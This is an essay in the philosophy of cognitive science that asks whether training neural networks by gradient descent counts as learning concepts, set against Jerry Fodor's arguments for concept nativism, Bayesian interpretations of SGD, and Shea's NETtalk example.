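# Does Gradient-Descent Training Count as Concept Learning? Neural Networks and Fodor's Nativist Argument

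## Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned, and how a network is trained

Concept nativism is the view that at least some concepts are innate. In its modest form, it holds that people build all their other concepts from a small innate stock, which includes sensory concepts such as RED and perhaps a few general ones such as CAUSE. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher of mind at Rutgers University, defended a much stronger form called radical concept nativism, which holds that nearly all concepts expressed by single words, including CARBURETOR, are innate rather than learned. Words in capitals name concepts, so DOG is the concept a person uses to think about dogs.

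Fodor took concepts to be parts of thoughts. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) explains that someone who has the concept CHOCOLATE can think about chocolate, want some and try to get some. Fodor argued that learning a concept would mean testing hypotheses about it. But a learner must already have the concept to state the right hypothesis, so the learner can't acquire it by testing that hypothesis.

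Artificial neural networks look like a counterexample to Fodor's claim that concepts cannot be learned. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which engineers usually set at random, so at the start nothing inside it is tuned to dogs or plural nouns. After the network has been trained on examples, researchers can find patterns of internal activity that are tuned to such things. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented an early case at a 2005 symposium where Fodor also spoke; their abstract appears in Niyogi, Snedeker and colleagues (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. They trained a small network to answer queries about the properties of objects, and its internal representations came to distinguish broad groups of objects first and finer ones later. Rogers and McClelland offered this as a model of how infants' concepts emerge.

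Laurence and Margolis doubted that networks have any special advantage here. They pointed out that some network models merely build concepts out of smaller "microfeatures", and Fodor's objections to definitions and prototypes apply unchanged to those models. Whether the counterexample works depends on exactly what Fodor's argument rules out, and he changed his mind about that more than once.

### Three versions of the argument

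Fodor's standard illustration is a card-sorting experiment. An experimenter invents a word, "flurg", to mean green, and asks a subject to say which cards are flurg, confirming or correcting each answer. The subject sees a green circle, hears that it is flurg, and guesses that flurg cards are the ones with circles. She rejects this guess when she is told that a red circle is not flurg. Eventually she settles on the hypothesis that flurg cards are the green ones, and sorts without mistakes.

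Psychologists call this concept learning. Fodor denied that it is, because the subject already needed the concept GREEN to form the correct hypothesis and even to register the evidence for it. She gained a belief about which concept goes with the word. *Fodor on concepts* (2013) reports his view that theories of learning are theories of belief fixation, and that they presuppose concepts without explaining their origin.

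Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, separate three versions of the argument that Fodor built on this observation. His 1975 book *The Language of Thought* concerns expressive power, the range of contents that a mind can represent by combining the concepts it has:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and confirming one of them.
2. A learner can frame hypotheses only out of concepts already in hand.
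3. If the target concept is a combination of those, the learner could already express it, so expressive power stays the same.
4. If the target is a primitive concept, one not composed of other concepts in the same mind, then no combination expresses it and the learner cannot frame the right hypothesis.
5. So learning cannot increase expressive power.

A learner who has the concepts CAUSE, GO and UP can assemble LIFT by hypothesizing that x lifts y when x causes y to go up. The combination is new, but the learner could already express its content. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming, where writing a new Python program doesn't expand what Python can express. They extend the point to neural networks, whose possible weight settings all exist before training starts. Fodor's 1975 book leaves unclear whether assembling LIFT counts as learning a concept.

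Fodor cleared that up in *The present status of the innateness controversy* (1981), and in favour of learning. A complex concept, he allowed, might at first exist only as a candidate hypothesis, shut off from memory, perception and reasoning, and become available to them once the evidence had confirmed it. That would be real learning. He then argued that it hardly ever happens, at least for concepts the size of a word. In the reconstruction by Laurence and Margolis, slightly condensed, the argument runs:

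1. Miracles and futuristic science aside, every concept is either learned or innate.
2. If people learn a concept, they do so by testing hypotheses.
3. Hypothesis testing can yield a new concept only if that concept has internal structure.
4. Word-sized concepts have no internal structure.
5. So people do not learn word-sized concepts, and these concepts are innate.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Fodor defended by looking for definitions and failing to find them. His best example is the verb "paint". Defining it as covering something with paint fails because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but does not paint them. If the definition also requires an agent, it wrongly counts someone who kicks a bucket of paint over their own shoes. If it requires an intention, it wrongly counts Michelangelo, who covered the Sistine ceiling with paint on purpose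 but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. If covering the surface must be the main intention of the act, the definition wrongly implies that Michelangelo paints his brush every time he dips it. BACHELOR does have a definition, but *50,000 Innate Concepts* explains that Fodor had by then come to regard such cases as atypical.

Fodor thought prototypes, meaning descriptions of typical instances, were no better, because they do not combine as concepts do. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but no one could infer from this that the typical pet fish is a goldfish. Even so, he told his readers that he did not expect to convince them and was not convinced himself.

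Laurence and Margolis noticed that the 1981 argument does not need hypothesis testing. If its opening premises are replaced with the claim that every concept is either innate or constructed from primitives, the same conclusion follows, because word-sized concepts lack structure. Showing that a network acquires its features without testing hypotheses therefore answers the original version of the argument but not this one.

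By 2005 Fodor had come to think that the dispute over definitions was beside the point. In the transcript of that year's symposium, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he briefly restated the old argument: (1) concept learning must be hypothesis testing; (2) a learner needs the primitive concepts to formulate the hypotheses, so cannot acquire them that way; (3) most concepts are primitive; (4) therefore most concepts are unlearned. He added that the second step, which empiricists from Locke onward had accepted without fuss, was not very original.

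Fodor then dropped the third step. Suppose that BACHELOR does mean UNMARRIED MAN. To learn it, a person has to confirm that BACHELOR is the concept that expresses the property of being an unmarried man, which requires thinking about that property. But anyone who can do that, Fodor said, already has the concept BACHELOR. He concluded that the concept can't be learned, whether or not it can be defined.

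His 2008 book, *LOT 2*, made this the official version. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, quote the key passages, which come to this:

1. To learn a concept C by hypothesis testing, one must evaluate a hypothesis such as "the C things are the ones that are green or triangular".
2. Evaluating it requires thinking of things as green or triangular.
3. Anyone who can think of things in that way already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, which is C.
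4. So hypothesis testing cannot be how anyone acquires a concept, whether primitive or complex.
5. No other process would count as learning.
6. So nobody learns any concept.

Fodor now held it to be true a priori that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

Margolis and Laurence reply with the example of a dancer who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves, and tries to work out the sequence by watching her classmates. Her first description of it contains mistakes, which she corrects over several viewings until only one move is missing. When she sees that move, she has all the evidence she needs, and only then does she put the whole sequence together as a single complex concept. Because she has the confirmation before she has the concept, the process is not circular. Margolis and Laurence concede that a less confident dancer would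 formulate the full sequence and then check it, which is closer to the situation Fodor described, though they think this would still be learning. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim of a priori impossibility, and this seems to be one. It does not show that primitive concepts can be learned, however, since the dancer already had the concept of each move.

Another weak point is the inference from having a thought to having already had the ability to think it. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) argues that this inference is invalid, because people sometimes do by luck what they have no ability to do. A mind that generates its hypotheses partly at random could arrive at the right one by luck, and so acquire a concept by testing that hypothesis.

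### What Fodor requires of learning

The premise that learning must be hypothesis testing can look arbitrary, because animals learn to avoid a food after one bad meal and people learn to swing a golf club, and neither seems to involve a hypothesis. Fodor bases the premise on a contrast between learning a concept and merely acquiring it.

Acquiring a concept means coming to have it in any way at all. A person might acquire COW through surgery, a pill or a blow to the head. Fodor counted these imaginary cases as acquisition but not as learning, because nothing in them is evidence for the result. If a person learns COW from meeting cows, those meetings must be evidence that COW applies to cows. Rule and Piantadosi describe the same requirement as one about explanation. There must be a psychological explanation of how the person got the concept, in which the data support what the person ends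 up with. If the whole explanation is a brute fact of physics or neurology, the person did not learn the concept. For example, someone who acquired SATURN on first seeing a swan would not have learned it, because seeing a swan is not evidence of what SATURN applies to. The premise comes from this requirement, because Fodor knew of only one process that meets it, the framing and confirming of hypotheses.

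Triggering is harder to classify than surgery because experience plays a part in it. In Fodor's account, an organism's biology supplies a concept and determines which stimuli trigger it. For someone with working eyes, seeing something red makes RED available but is not evidence for it. Gross and Rey, in *Innateness*, compare triggering to Niels Jerne's account of the immune system, in which antibodies exist before the disease arrives and exposure only activates them. They also quote Fodor's statement that people learn triggered concepts in consequence of experience but do not learn them from experience.

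Fodor saw a difficulty with this, which he called the d/D problem. If the link between a trigger and its concept can be arbitrary, why do people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and never from giraffes? Hypothesis testing would explain the match, since doorknobs are the best evidence about doorknobs, but Fodor had ruled it out. Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, replies that hypothesis testing raises a version of the same question, because we would still have to explain why seeing doorknobs prompts hypotheses about doorknobs. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agreed with Fodor that people do not generally get their concepts by confirming definitions. But he thought triggering was the wrong model for many concepts, because the experience behind them is not arbitrary and the mind does process it. That leaves room for a kind of acquisition that is neither triggering nor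 hypothesis testing.

None of this shows that unlearned concepts are innate. In Fodor's 1981 sense, a concept is innate if biology determines both that the organism can have it and which stimuli trigger it, so a triggered concept counts as innate even if the trigger comes years later. But something can be neither learned nor innate. Laurence and Margolis give the example of catching a cold, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Samet. Fodor said in the 2005 talk, "That concepts can't be learned doesn't of course show that they are innate." He mentioned imprinting and the setting of grammatical parameters as ways a mind might acquire something without learning it.

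He was less careful in the written abstract for the same symposium, which Niyogi and colleagues printed, where he called it unavoidable that the base concepts are innate. Commentators also disagree about the 2008 book. Japola-DesVergnes takes it to imply that all concepts are innate, whereas Margolis and Laurence report that Fodor had given up radical nativism and allowed that there may be no innate concepts at all. Their reading fits his remark of 2005 and his suggestion in 2008 that a brute process in the brain turns learned stereotypes into concepts. Fodor therefore came to reject the first premise of his 1981 argument, that every concept is either learned or innate. So a proof that training a network is not learning would not show that the features were there before training.

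### How a network is trained

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes the usual layout, in which input units receive the data, output units deliver the answer, and hidden units lie in between. The units all compute much the same function, so what a particular network does depends mostly on its weights.

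Training requires a measure of error, called the loss, and a procedure for reducing it, usually gradient descent. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The procedure then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with more data.

A single unit with one input is enough to show the whole procedure. The unit used here is a logistic classifier, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) cover in a textbook chapter, *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. It has a weight w and a bias b, which it adds whatever the input is. For an input x, it computes z = wx + b and then the output p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is always between 0 and 1 and serves as the estimated probability that the right answer is "yes". Suppose w and b both start at 0, and the training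 example has input 1 and target 1, meaning that "yes" is correct.

1. **Output.** z = 0 × 1 + 0 = 0, so p = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The unit is undecided.
2. **Loss.** With a target of 1, the standard loss is −ln p, which is 0.69 here and would be 0 for a perfect answer.
3. **Gradient.** The loss changes with p at the rate −1/p = −2, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p) = 0.25. Multiplied together, these give −0.5, which is simply the output minus the target. Since z changes one for one with b, and with w at the rate x = 1, the gradient is −0.5 for the weight and −0.5 for the bias.
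4. **Update.** With a step size of 1, subtracting the gradient turns both w and b from 0 into 0.5.
5. **New output.** z = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and the loss has fallen to 0.31.

If the same example is presented again, the error is smaller (0.27 instead of 0.5), so the step is smaller, and the output rises to 0.82. The example supplied an input and a target but not the right value for w, and the gap between target and output determined the direction and size of the change. The first step also raised the output for an input of 0, which appeared in no example, from 0.5 to 0.62, because the bias contributes to every output.

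This unit has no hidden layer, so no internal response to anything could have formed in it. In a layered network, a method called backpropagation also calculates the gradient for the hidden weights, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, much as the third step above did for one unit. The targets still apply only to the output. The *Connectionism* entry uses the example of a network that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. Its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and each training photograph has a label. No one gives the network a target for jawlines. If a hidden unit comes to respond to them, it is because small changes in that direction reduced the error in the network's output. Language models are trained on the same principle, with billions of weights instead of two and the next word of a text as the target.

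A feature is a pattern or direction in a network's activity that responds to some property of the input and affects the output. It is sometimes a single unit, but more often it is a direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of many units.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic unit like the one above, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict from the activity alone whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the activity contains that information, although the network may not use it.

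A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activity as closely as possible by combining only a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then examine which inputs make each feature active. Unlike with a probe, they do not have to choose a property in advance.

### Four questions in the word "learned"

Suppose that training leaves an image network with a direction in its activity that responds to dogs. To say that the network has learned the concept of a dog is to make several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

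The trained network has something new, in that no direction in its activity played this role before. But Fodor's 1975 argument concerns what a system can express, and Gross and Rey distinguish three ways of having a concept: a symbol for it may be active in some mental process, a symbol for it may exist but never have been activated, or the system may only be able to construct an expression with that content from symbols it has. A system can therefore have a concept in the third sense before it has it in the first.

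An engineer can copy a trained network's weights onto another machine in a few seconds. The second network then has the same dog feature without ever having received a picture of a dog, much like Fodor's case of a surgical implant. The two networks are identical, so if only the first learned the feature, the difference must lie in their histories, and in whether the pictures contributed to the result as evidence.

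Even in the one-unit example, a designer chose the logistic function, the coding of the input, the loss, the step size and the starting values. No empiricist denied that learning needs some machinery. Japola-DesVergnes stresses that innate machinery for forming concepts differs from innate concepts, and Fodor conceded this in 1998 when he wrote that acquiring RED requires only innate senses. So a list of everything the designer supplied does not settle whether the concept was built in.

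The dog feature helps a network sort pictures, and many psychologists have treated sorting as the test for having a concept. Fodor argued in 2005 that they had the relation backwards. People sort dogs from other things by thinking about which things are dogs, so sorting is a symptom of having the concept DOG and does not amount to having it. By that standard, a network could label every dog photograph correctly and still lack the concept if nothing in it amounts to thinking about dogs.

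## Whether a weight update tests a hypothesis

Fodor's first premise is that learning a concept means forming hypotheses and confirming one of them. If gradient descent does this, his charge of circularity applies to networks as much as to people. Otherwise the charge doesn't apply to networks, though Fodor could still deny that training is learning. The mathematics of training fits the description of hypothesis testing surprisingly well.

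### Weights as hypotheses

Each setting of a network's weights determines a function from inputs to outputs. Rule and Piantadosi treat each setting as a different hypothesis about how to get from data to judgments, so an update revises the hypothesis based on evidence. The one-unit classifier described earlier started with the hypothesis that "yes" and "no" are equally likely for every input. One example moved it to a hypothesis that favours "yes".

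The loss strengthens the comparison because it is based on likelihood, the statistical term for how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The loss for a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This probability is the likelihood, so when the loss falls, the log-likelihood rises by the same amount. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, adds up −ln p over all the examples. The weights with the lowest cross-entropy are therefore the ones that make the data most probable.

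Bayesian inference also takes account of how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis given the data (the posterior) is proportional to its likelihood multiplied by its earlier probability (the prior). Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on 0 with variance s². The prior for a weight w is then proportional to e^(−w²/2s²), and taking the negative logarithm of the posterior gives:

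−ln P(weights | data) = cross-entropy + (sum of squared weights)/2s² + a constant

Engineers often keep a network's weights small by adding a penalty on their squares to the loss. Minimizing cross-entropy plus this penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable weights given the data, assuming a Gaussian prior.

Without the penalty, repeatedly presenting the same example to the one-unit classifier would keep pushing its output towards 1. With the penalty and s = 1, the loss is −ln p + (w² + b²)/2. Its gradient is zero when w and b both equal 1 − p, which is about 0.34, so the output p is about 0.66. These are the most probable values of w and b for someone who expected small weights and has seen one "yes".

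### How closely training matches Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every possible setting of the weights, whereas a trained network has only one setting. Researchers have therefore asked whether the setting reached by training is like a random draw from the posterior.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can approximate Bayesian inference. SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. If the step size stays constant, the weights keep moving around a minimum of the loss, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt and colleagues calculated the spread of this movement and the step size that brings it closest to the spread of the posterior. In linear and logistic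 regression they got a close match.

Mandt and colleagues' derivation assumes that the batch noise is Gaussian and roughly constant across the region, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. They warned that these assumptions often fail early in training, before the weights get near a minimum. This is a problem for applying the derivation to concept learning, because the early phase is when a network goes from random weights to useful ones.

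In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured the match directly by training the same small network a million times from different random weights. The network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. The researchers then recorded the network's labels for 100 further images and counted that string of labels as the function it had found. There are about 10^30 possible strings.

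For comparison, they estimated each string's probability under the Bayesian posterior, which is roughly how often the string would turn up if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. Drawing weights this way is impossible in practice, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two methods had 913 strings in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian sample. A few tens of strings made up 90% of each. The researchers found similar agreement for other kinds of network, for film reviews and pictures of clothes, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that SGD behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian sampler, and that settings such as the batch size make smaller differences. They attributed most of a network's ability to generalize to a bias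 toward simple functions that it has before training.

This is good evidence about the outcome of training, at least for small networks that sort things into two classes. It is weaker evidence about the features networks learn, because two networks can give the same 100 labels and still differ internally.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) limits the comparison. The bowl assumption is false for neural networks in general, because their minima have flat directions along which the weights can change without affecting the loss. Hennick and De Baerdemacker modelled late training as diffusion through a porous material, and predicted that SGD settles into a distorted version of the posterior that favours the regions it can reach easily. To test this, they trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the posterior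 did, but after the correction their theory prescribes, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where 0 would be a perfect match. However, they chose the scale of the correction by checking which value fitted best, so the match is weaker evidence for the theory than it would otherwise be. The theory also does not fully cover Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

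Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region of weight space depends on how much of the initialization distribution the region and its surroundings take up. They argue that this match does not hold within a region.

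One variant of training, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, does sample from the posterior if it runs for long enough. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives which noise level and penalties correspond to which priors. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses the same equivalence to study the emergence of copy heads, components that copy an earlier item from the input. So researchers still use the Bayesian reading to explain how internal structure forms.

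But ordinary training does not include this added noise. The random choice of batches also produces noise, and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that this noise would have the same effect if it were equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space, but in practice it is not that uniform. Scherlis and Belrose add that even with the right noise, sampling properly from the posterior of a deep network would take unrealistically long.

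### What the network represents

Even a perfect match would concern only the distribution of results, and two processes can produce the same results in different ways. The subject in Fodor's card-sorting experiment has a guess in mind and drops it when the evidence goes against it. It is hard to find anything similar in a network.

After its first update, the one-unit classifier has a weight of 0.5, but nothing in it represents that fact or the generalization that larger inputs are more likely to be "yes". Its output of 0.73 arguably represents something, but only about the input it has just received. The classifier also holds no rival candidates, since each update overwrites the old weights. The training program calculates the loss, which is not among the classifier's inputs.

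Gradient descent doesn't check whether the new weights are better than the old ones. The earlier example gave the new loss to show that the step had worked, but the procedure doesn't require calculating it. The next step uses the error at the new weights only to find the next direction, and it doesn't restore the old weights if the loss has gone up.

Many sampling methods do include such a check, called the Metropolis–Hastings correction. They propose a change, compare the new candidate with the old one, and then accept or reject it. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) explains that a Langevin sampler without this correction is the same as plain SGD, except that its noise is independent and Gaussian, while SGD's batch noise is structured. SGD therefore lacks the step of a textbook sampler that most resembles testing a hypothesis.

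In the transcript of the 2005 symposium *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, Timothy Rogers, who built the network with James McClelland, likewise says that their approach has "no explicit hypotheses" about concepts. In their account, people have knowledge structures that lead them to predict unobserved properties from observed ones, and a learning process adjusts these structures when a prediction fails.

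Rogers illustrated this with his infant son, who might one day see a man shouting to a dog. Most animals run away when someone shouts at them, so the boy expects the dog to do the same. It runs to the man instead, and the mismatch improves the boy's later predictions about dogs, though he never considers a hypothesis about what dogs are.

Jesse Snedeker, a Harvard psychologist who moderated the discussion, was wary of this kind of answer. She said that several speakers had denied that learning is explicit hypothesis testing, yet their theories still seemed to contain primitives from which everything else was built. Her complaint is reasonable, but it concerns what a system could come to represent, not whether it tests hypotheses as it learns.

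A defender of the Bayesian reading could reply that the hypotheses are implicit in the weights, but an observer can find implicit hypotheses almost anywhere. Physicists first used Langevin's equation to describe a particle jostled by the molecules of a liquid. If a force also acts on the particle, the particle ends up in each place with a probability proportional to e^(−energy/temperature). We could call the energy a negative log posterior and say that the particle is sampling hypotheses, but nobody believes that it is testing anything. Networks differ from particles in an important way, because training data determine the "energy" and so help to explain where the weights end up. This may matter a great deal to whether training is learning, but it doesn't mean that the network contains a hypothesis.

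The learner may be the whole system, including the training program, which stores the weights and the loss, but only as numbers. The program would handle a weight of 0.5 the same way if the labels were about plural nouns instead of dogs. At the symposium, Fodor made a similar objection to Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who had proposed a Bayesian account of how children learn about causes. He said that her model was purely formal and "doesn't care what the values of the variables are", and that the same issue comes up with connectionism, the study of minds as neural networks.

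Engineers sometimes test rival hypotheses about dogs, for example when they train several networks and keep the one that does best on new pictures. But those hypotheses belong to the engineers, who already have the concept DOG.

### Which kind of hypothesis makes the argument circular

Fodor's charge of circularity depends on what the learner must think about to consider a hypothesis. If the hypothesis exists only in an observer's description of the learner, only the observer needs the concept.

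The card-sorting subject also needed the concept GREEN to register the evidence. A network's evidence consists of pixel values and a target number, and the training program can calculate an error even if nothing in the network means "dog".

"Hypothesis testing" therefore has two senses, and the argument needs both. In the broad sense, it covers any process that moves a system towards states that fit the data better. Training tests hypotheses in this sense, and perhaps all learning does, but this involves no circularity. In the narrow sense, the learner represents the hypothesis it tests, which does raise the threat of circularity. Gradient descent does not test hypotheses in this sense, so it is a possible exception to the premise that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. Fodor defended that premise in 2005 largely on the grounds that nobody apart from the behaviourists had offered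 an alternative, but gradient descent looks like one. He could reply that training is not learning, but that would need a separate argument.

Fodor's objection to Gopnik doesn't close the gap either. He was right that a calculation over weights and labels does not explain why some direction in a network's activity should be about dogs. But for the same reason, the calculation gives no reason to say that the network had to think about dogs beforehand.

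### Lucky hypotheses

In *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, Michael Deigan argues that Fodor's reasoning has a gap even if concept learning must be hypothesis testing and a learner of the concept C must consider a hypothesis about Cs. Fodor must also assume that anyone able to think about Cs has the concept C, which Deigan accepts, and that anyone who does something was able to do it, which he rejects. For example, someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and gets number 58 did not have the ability to draw number 58.

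Deigan applies this to a model of theory learning by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum. In the example, a child divides objects into magnets, which attract each other, and everything else, which does nothing. The learning algorithm makes random changes to her theory, keeping those that improve its fit with her observations and sometimes those that worsen it. One random change introduces a third class of objects, which magnets attract but which do not attract each other. The new theory fits better, so she keeps it, and from then on she can think of things as magnetic whenever she needs to. Her first thought about magnetic things happened by chance, but she gained the ability to have such thoughts because the evidence supported the theory.

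One objection is that testing a hypothesis is systematic, so a learner who can test a hypothesis must be able to think it. Deigan answers with the example of a terrible golfer whose wild shot happens to land a foot from the hole. The golfer can make the putt from there, but he lacks the ability to get a birdie on that hole. Likewise, a learner can test a hypothesis reached by luck without being able to come up with it again. Deigan admits that real learners may not work like this, since some might be able to rethink any thought they have had once.

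Another objection is that a learner can draw a hypothesis at random only if the learner already has it. Deigan replies that the algorithm builds each hypothesis as needed, much as a speaker can produce an English sentence without having stored it.

Chance enters the training of a network mainly through the initial weights and the choice of batches. In the magnet example, chance produces the new theory and the data determine only whether it is kept, whereas in gradient descent the data also shape the candidate. The initial draw practically never produces the finished network. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of drawing, from the initialization distribution, a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Other settings would presumably work just as well, so the chance of drawing some adequate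 network is higher, but the draw clearly provides only a starting point, which training then changes using gradients calculated from the data.

Guess & Check, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one has a low enough loss, is much closer to what Deigan has in mind. Scherlis and Belrose report that on very simple tasks the networks it finds generalize much like those trained by gradient descent. So two procedures can give similar results even though only one generates candidates at random and then tests them.

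The results of training don't look lucky either. By Deigan's standard, someone who succeeds by luck would almost certainly fail if they tried again. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, most of the million runs ended in one of a few tens of functions, out of 10^30 possible functions. Chance affected which of these a network found, but had little to do with whether the network learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Training is more like dropping a marble into a bowl, where it rolls to the bottom from wherever it lands, than like drawing ball 58. Luck could play a larger role if a feature formed from only some starting weights.

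An engineer can also remove chance from training. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed. If the engineer reuses the seed and keeps the batch order and all the arithmetic the same, a second run goes through exactly the same weights as the first. If escaping Fodor's circle depended on real randomness, a run that used it might count as learning a concept while an exact replay of that run did not, which would be very odd.

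Deigan doesn't have to accept that consequence. A hole-in-one that depends on a gust of wind is lucky even though the gust obeys the laws of physics, because a slightly different gust would have ruined the shot. This kind of luck depends on how easily things could have gone differently, so a deterministic process can involve it too.

Networks don't need luck, however. The one-unit classifier started from zero, received one example, and improved without any. A deterministic run on a large network avoids the circle for the same reason that a random one does: training never requires a hypothesis stated in terms of the dog feature before that feature exists. The reliability of training also doesn't show that the network had the feature from the start. An untrained network that would form a dog feature from almost any starting weights has the capacity to acquire one, just as a newborn has the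 capacity to acquire Dutch but doesn't yet know any.

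## Whether training is learning or mere causal change

A nativist can grant that weight updates test no hypotheses and conclude that training therefore isn't learning. If nothing is tested, training is just one physical event causing another, like a blow to the head that happens to rearrange someone's neurons. On this view, the network may end up with useful new features, but it did not learn them. In 1975 Fodor held that learning consists only in rational transitions between representations, and the arithmetic of gradient descent doesn't look like a rational transition.

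Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, accepts most of this description in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*. He agrees that a network does not form new representations by reasoning from ones it already had. But he denies that this makes training the same kind of process as a blow to the head.

### Fodor's dilemma about distributed representations

Shea starts from Fodor's objection to connectionism. Connectionists say that networks have distributed representations, meaning that a pattern of activity across many units represents something that no single unit represents. Fodor asked what these representations are distributed over, and he saw only two possible answers.

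If the answer is neurons, he thought, connectionism is true but dull. Nobody believes that the brain has a single cell for each person or thing it represents, and the brain has to implement whatever a psychological theory describes somehow. Shea adds that the modellers don't mean neurons, since many of them deny that each unit in a model corresponds to one.

If a network builds its representations out of other representations, connectionism is nothing new. Fodor read the philosopher Paul Churchland as describing a network of this kind, in which each hidden unit represents some complicated microfeature and a pattern across the hidden layer represents a weighted combination of microfeatures. Fodor thought that attempts to build complex representations out of simpler ones, using definitions and prototypes, had already failed.

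Shea replies that units can carry information without representing anything. A unit carries correlational information about dogs if its activation changes the probability that the picture contains a dog. This is a very weak condition. Smoke carries correlational information about fire, and a hidden unit with random weights carries some about many properties of its input. Representation requires more, because a representation can be correct or incorrect. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, but they agree that correlation alone is not enough, and Shea's argument requires only this last claim.

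Shea gives the example of a colour-sorting network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell described in 2000. For each patch of colour, a spectrophotometer measured the reflected light at 12 wavelengths. The researchers scaled each reading to a whole number from 0 to 255 and wrote it as eight binary digits, so 211 became 11010011. This gave 96 digits, one for each input unit. He finds it very hard to see any single input unit as representing anything, because its 0 or 1 makes sense only as part of an eight-digit number.

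Such units can still help to explain how a representation develops. Shea therefore divides up a network differently for different purposes. The vehicles of content, such as patterns across the hidden layer, carry the representations and explain what a trained network does with an input. The developmental units explain how the network came to have those patterns, and may be single units that merely carry correlational information. Fodor's dilemma assumes that the vehicles and the developmental units are the same. If they aren't, a representation can be distributed over developmental units that are not themselves representations. These units aren't mere hardware either, because the explanation depends on what their activity correlates with, not on what they are made of.

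Shea thinks Fodor conflated the two because of a deeper assumption, which Shea calls explanation by content: whenever a psychological process produces a new representation, the change must make sense as a transition from existing representations, given what they all represent. Inferring from wet streets that it has rained is such a transition. The assumption came naturally to Fodor, since he thought the central achievement of cognitive science was to explain behaviour by rational transitions between representations. It also leads to nativism, because if a concept's content can't be reached from the contents a person already has, then no psychological process can have produced the concept, and in 1981 Fodor classed whatever had no such origin as innate.

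Most of Fodor's critics accepted that concept learning starts from existing representations, but they looked for ways in which these could help to produce a new one without being parts of it. Shea makes the more radical claim that the starting materials need not represent anything.

### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

To show that this happens, Shea uses NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. NETtalk converts English text into codes for phonemes, the sounds that make up spoken words. A simple table matching letters to sounds can't do this, because the same letter can stand for different sounds. The letter y, for example, stands for a consonant in "yes" and a vowel in "happy".

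Before training, the weights were arbitrary. Each piece of text produced a pattern of activity in the hidden layer that inevitably carried correlational information about the text, but these patterns did not form groups related to pronunciation. After training, they formed two clusters, one for vowels and one for consonants. The network came to make this division as an intermediate step in producing phonemes, although the training targets specified phonemes and did not label them as vowels or consonants.

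Whether the clusters represent vowels and consonants depends on what gives a state its content. There is no agreed theory of content, so Shea tries two.

The first is Fodor's own asymmetric dependence theory. It starts from the idea that a symbol means zebra if zebras reliably cause it. But a horse in poor light may cause it too, so the theory must explain why the symbol doesn't mean "zebra or horse in poor light". Fodor answers that horses cause the symbol only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing it, horses would stop as well, but not the other way round.

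Before training, the activity of NETtalk's hidden layer correlates with many things, but Shea sees no such dependence among these correlations. After training, one cluster correlates with both vowels and certain letter shapes. Shea argues that the correlation with shapes depends on the correlation with vowels, because the correlation with shapes would not have arisen in training if tracking vowels had not helped the network produce the right phonemes. He concludes that the cluster represents vowels.

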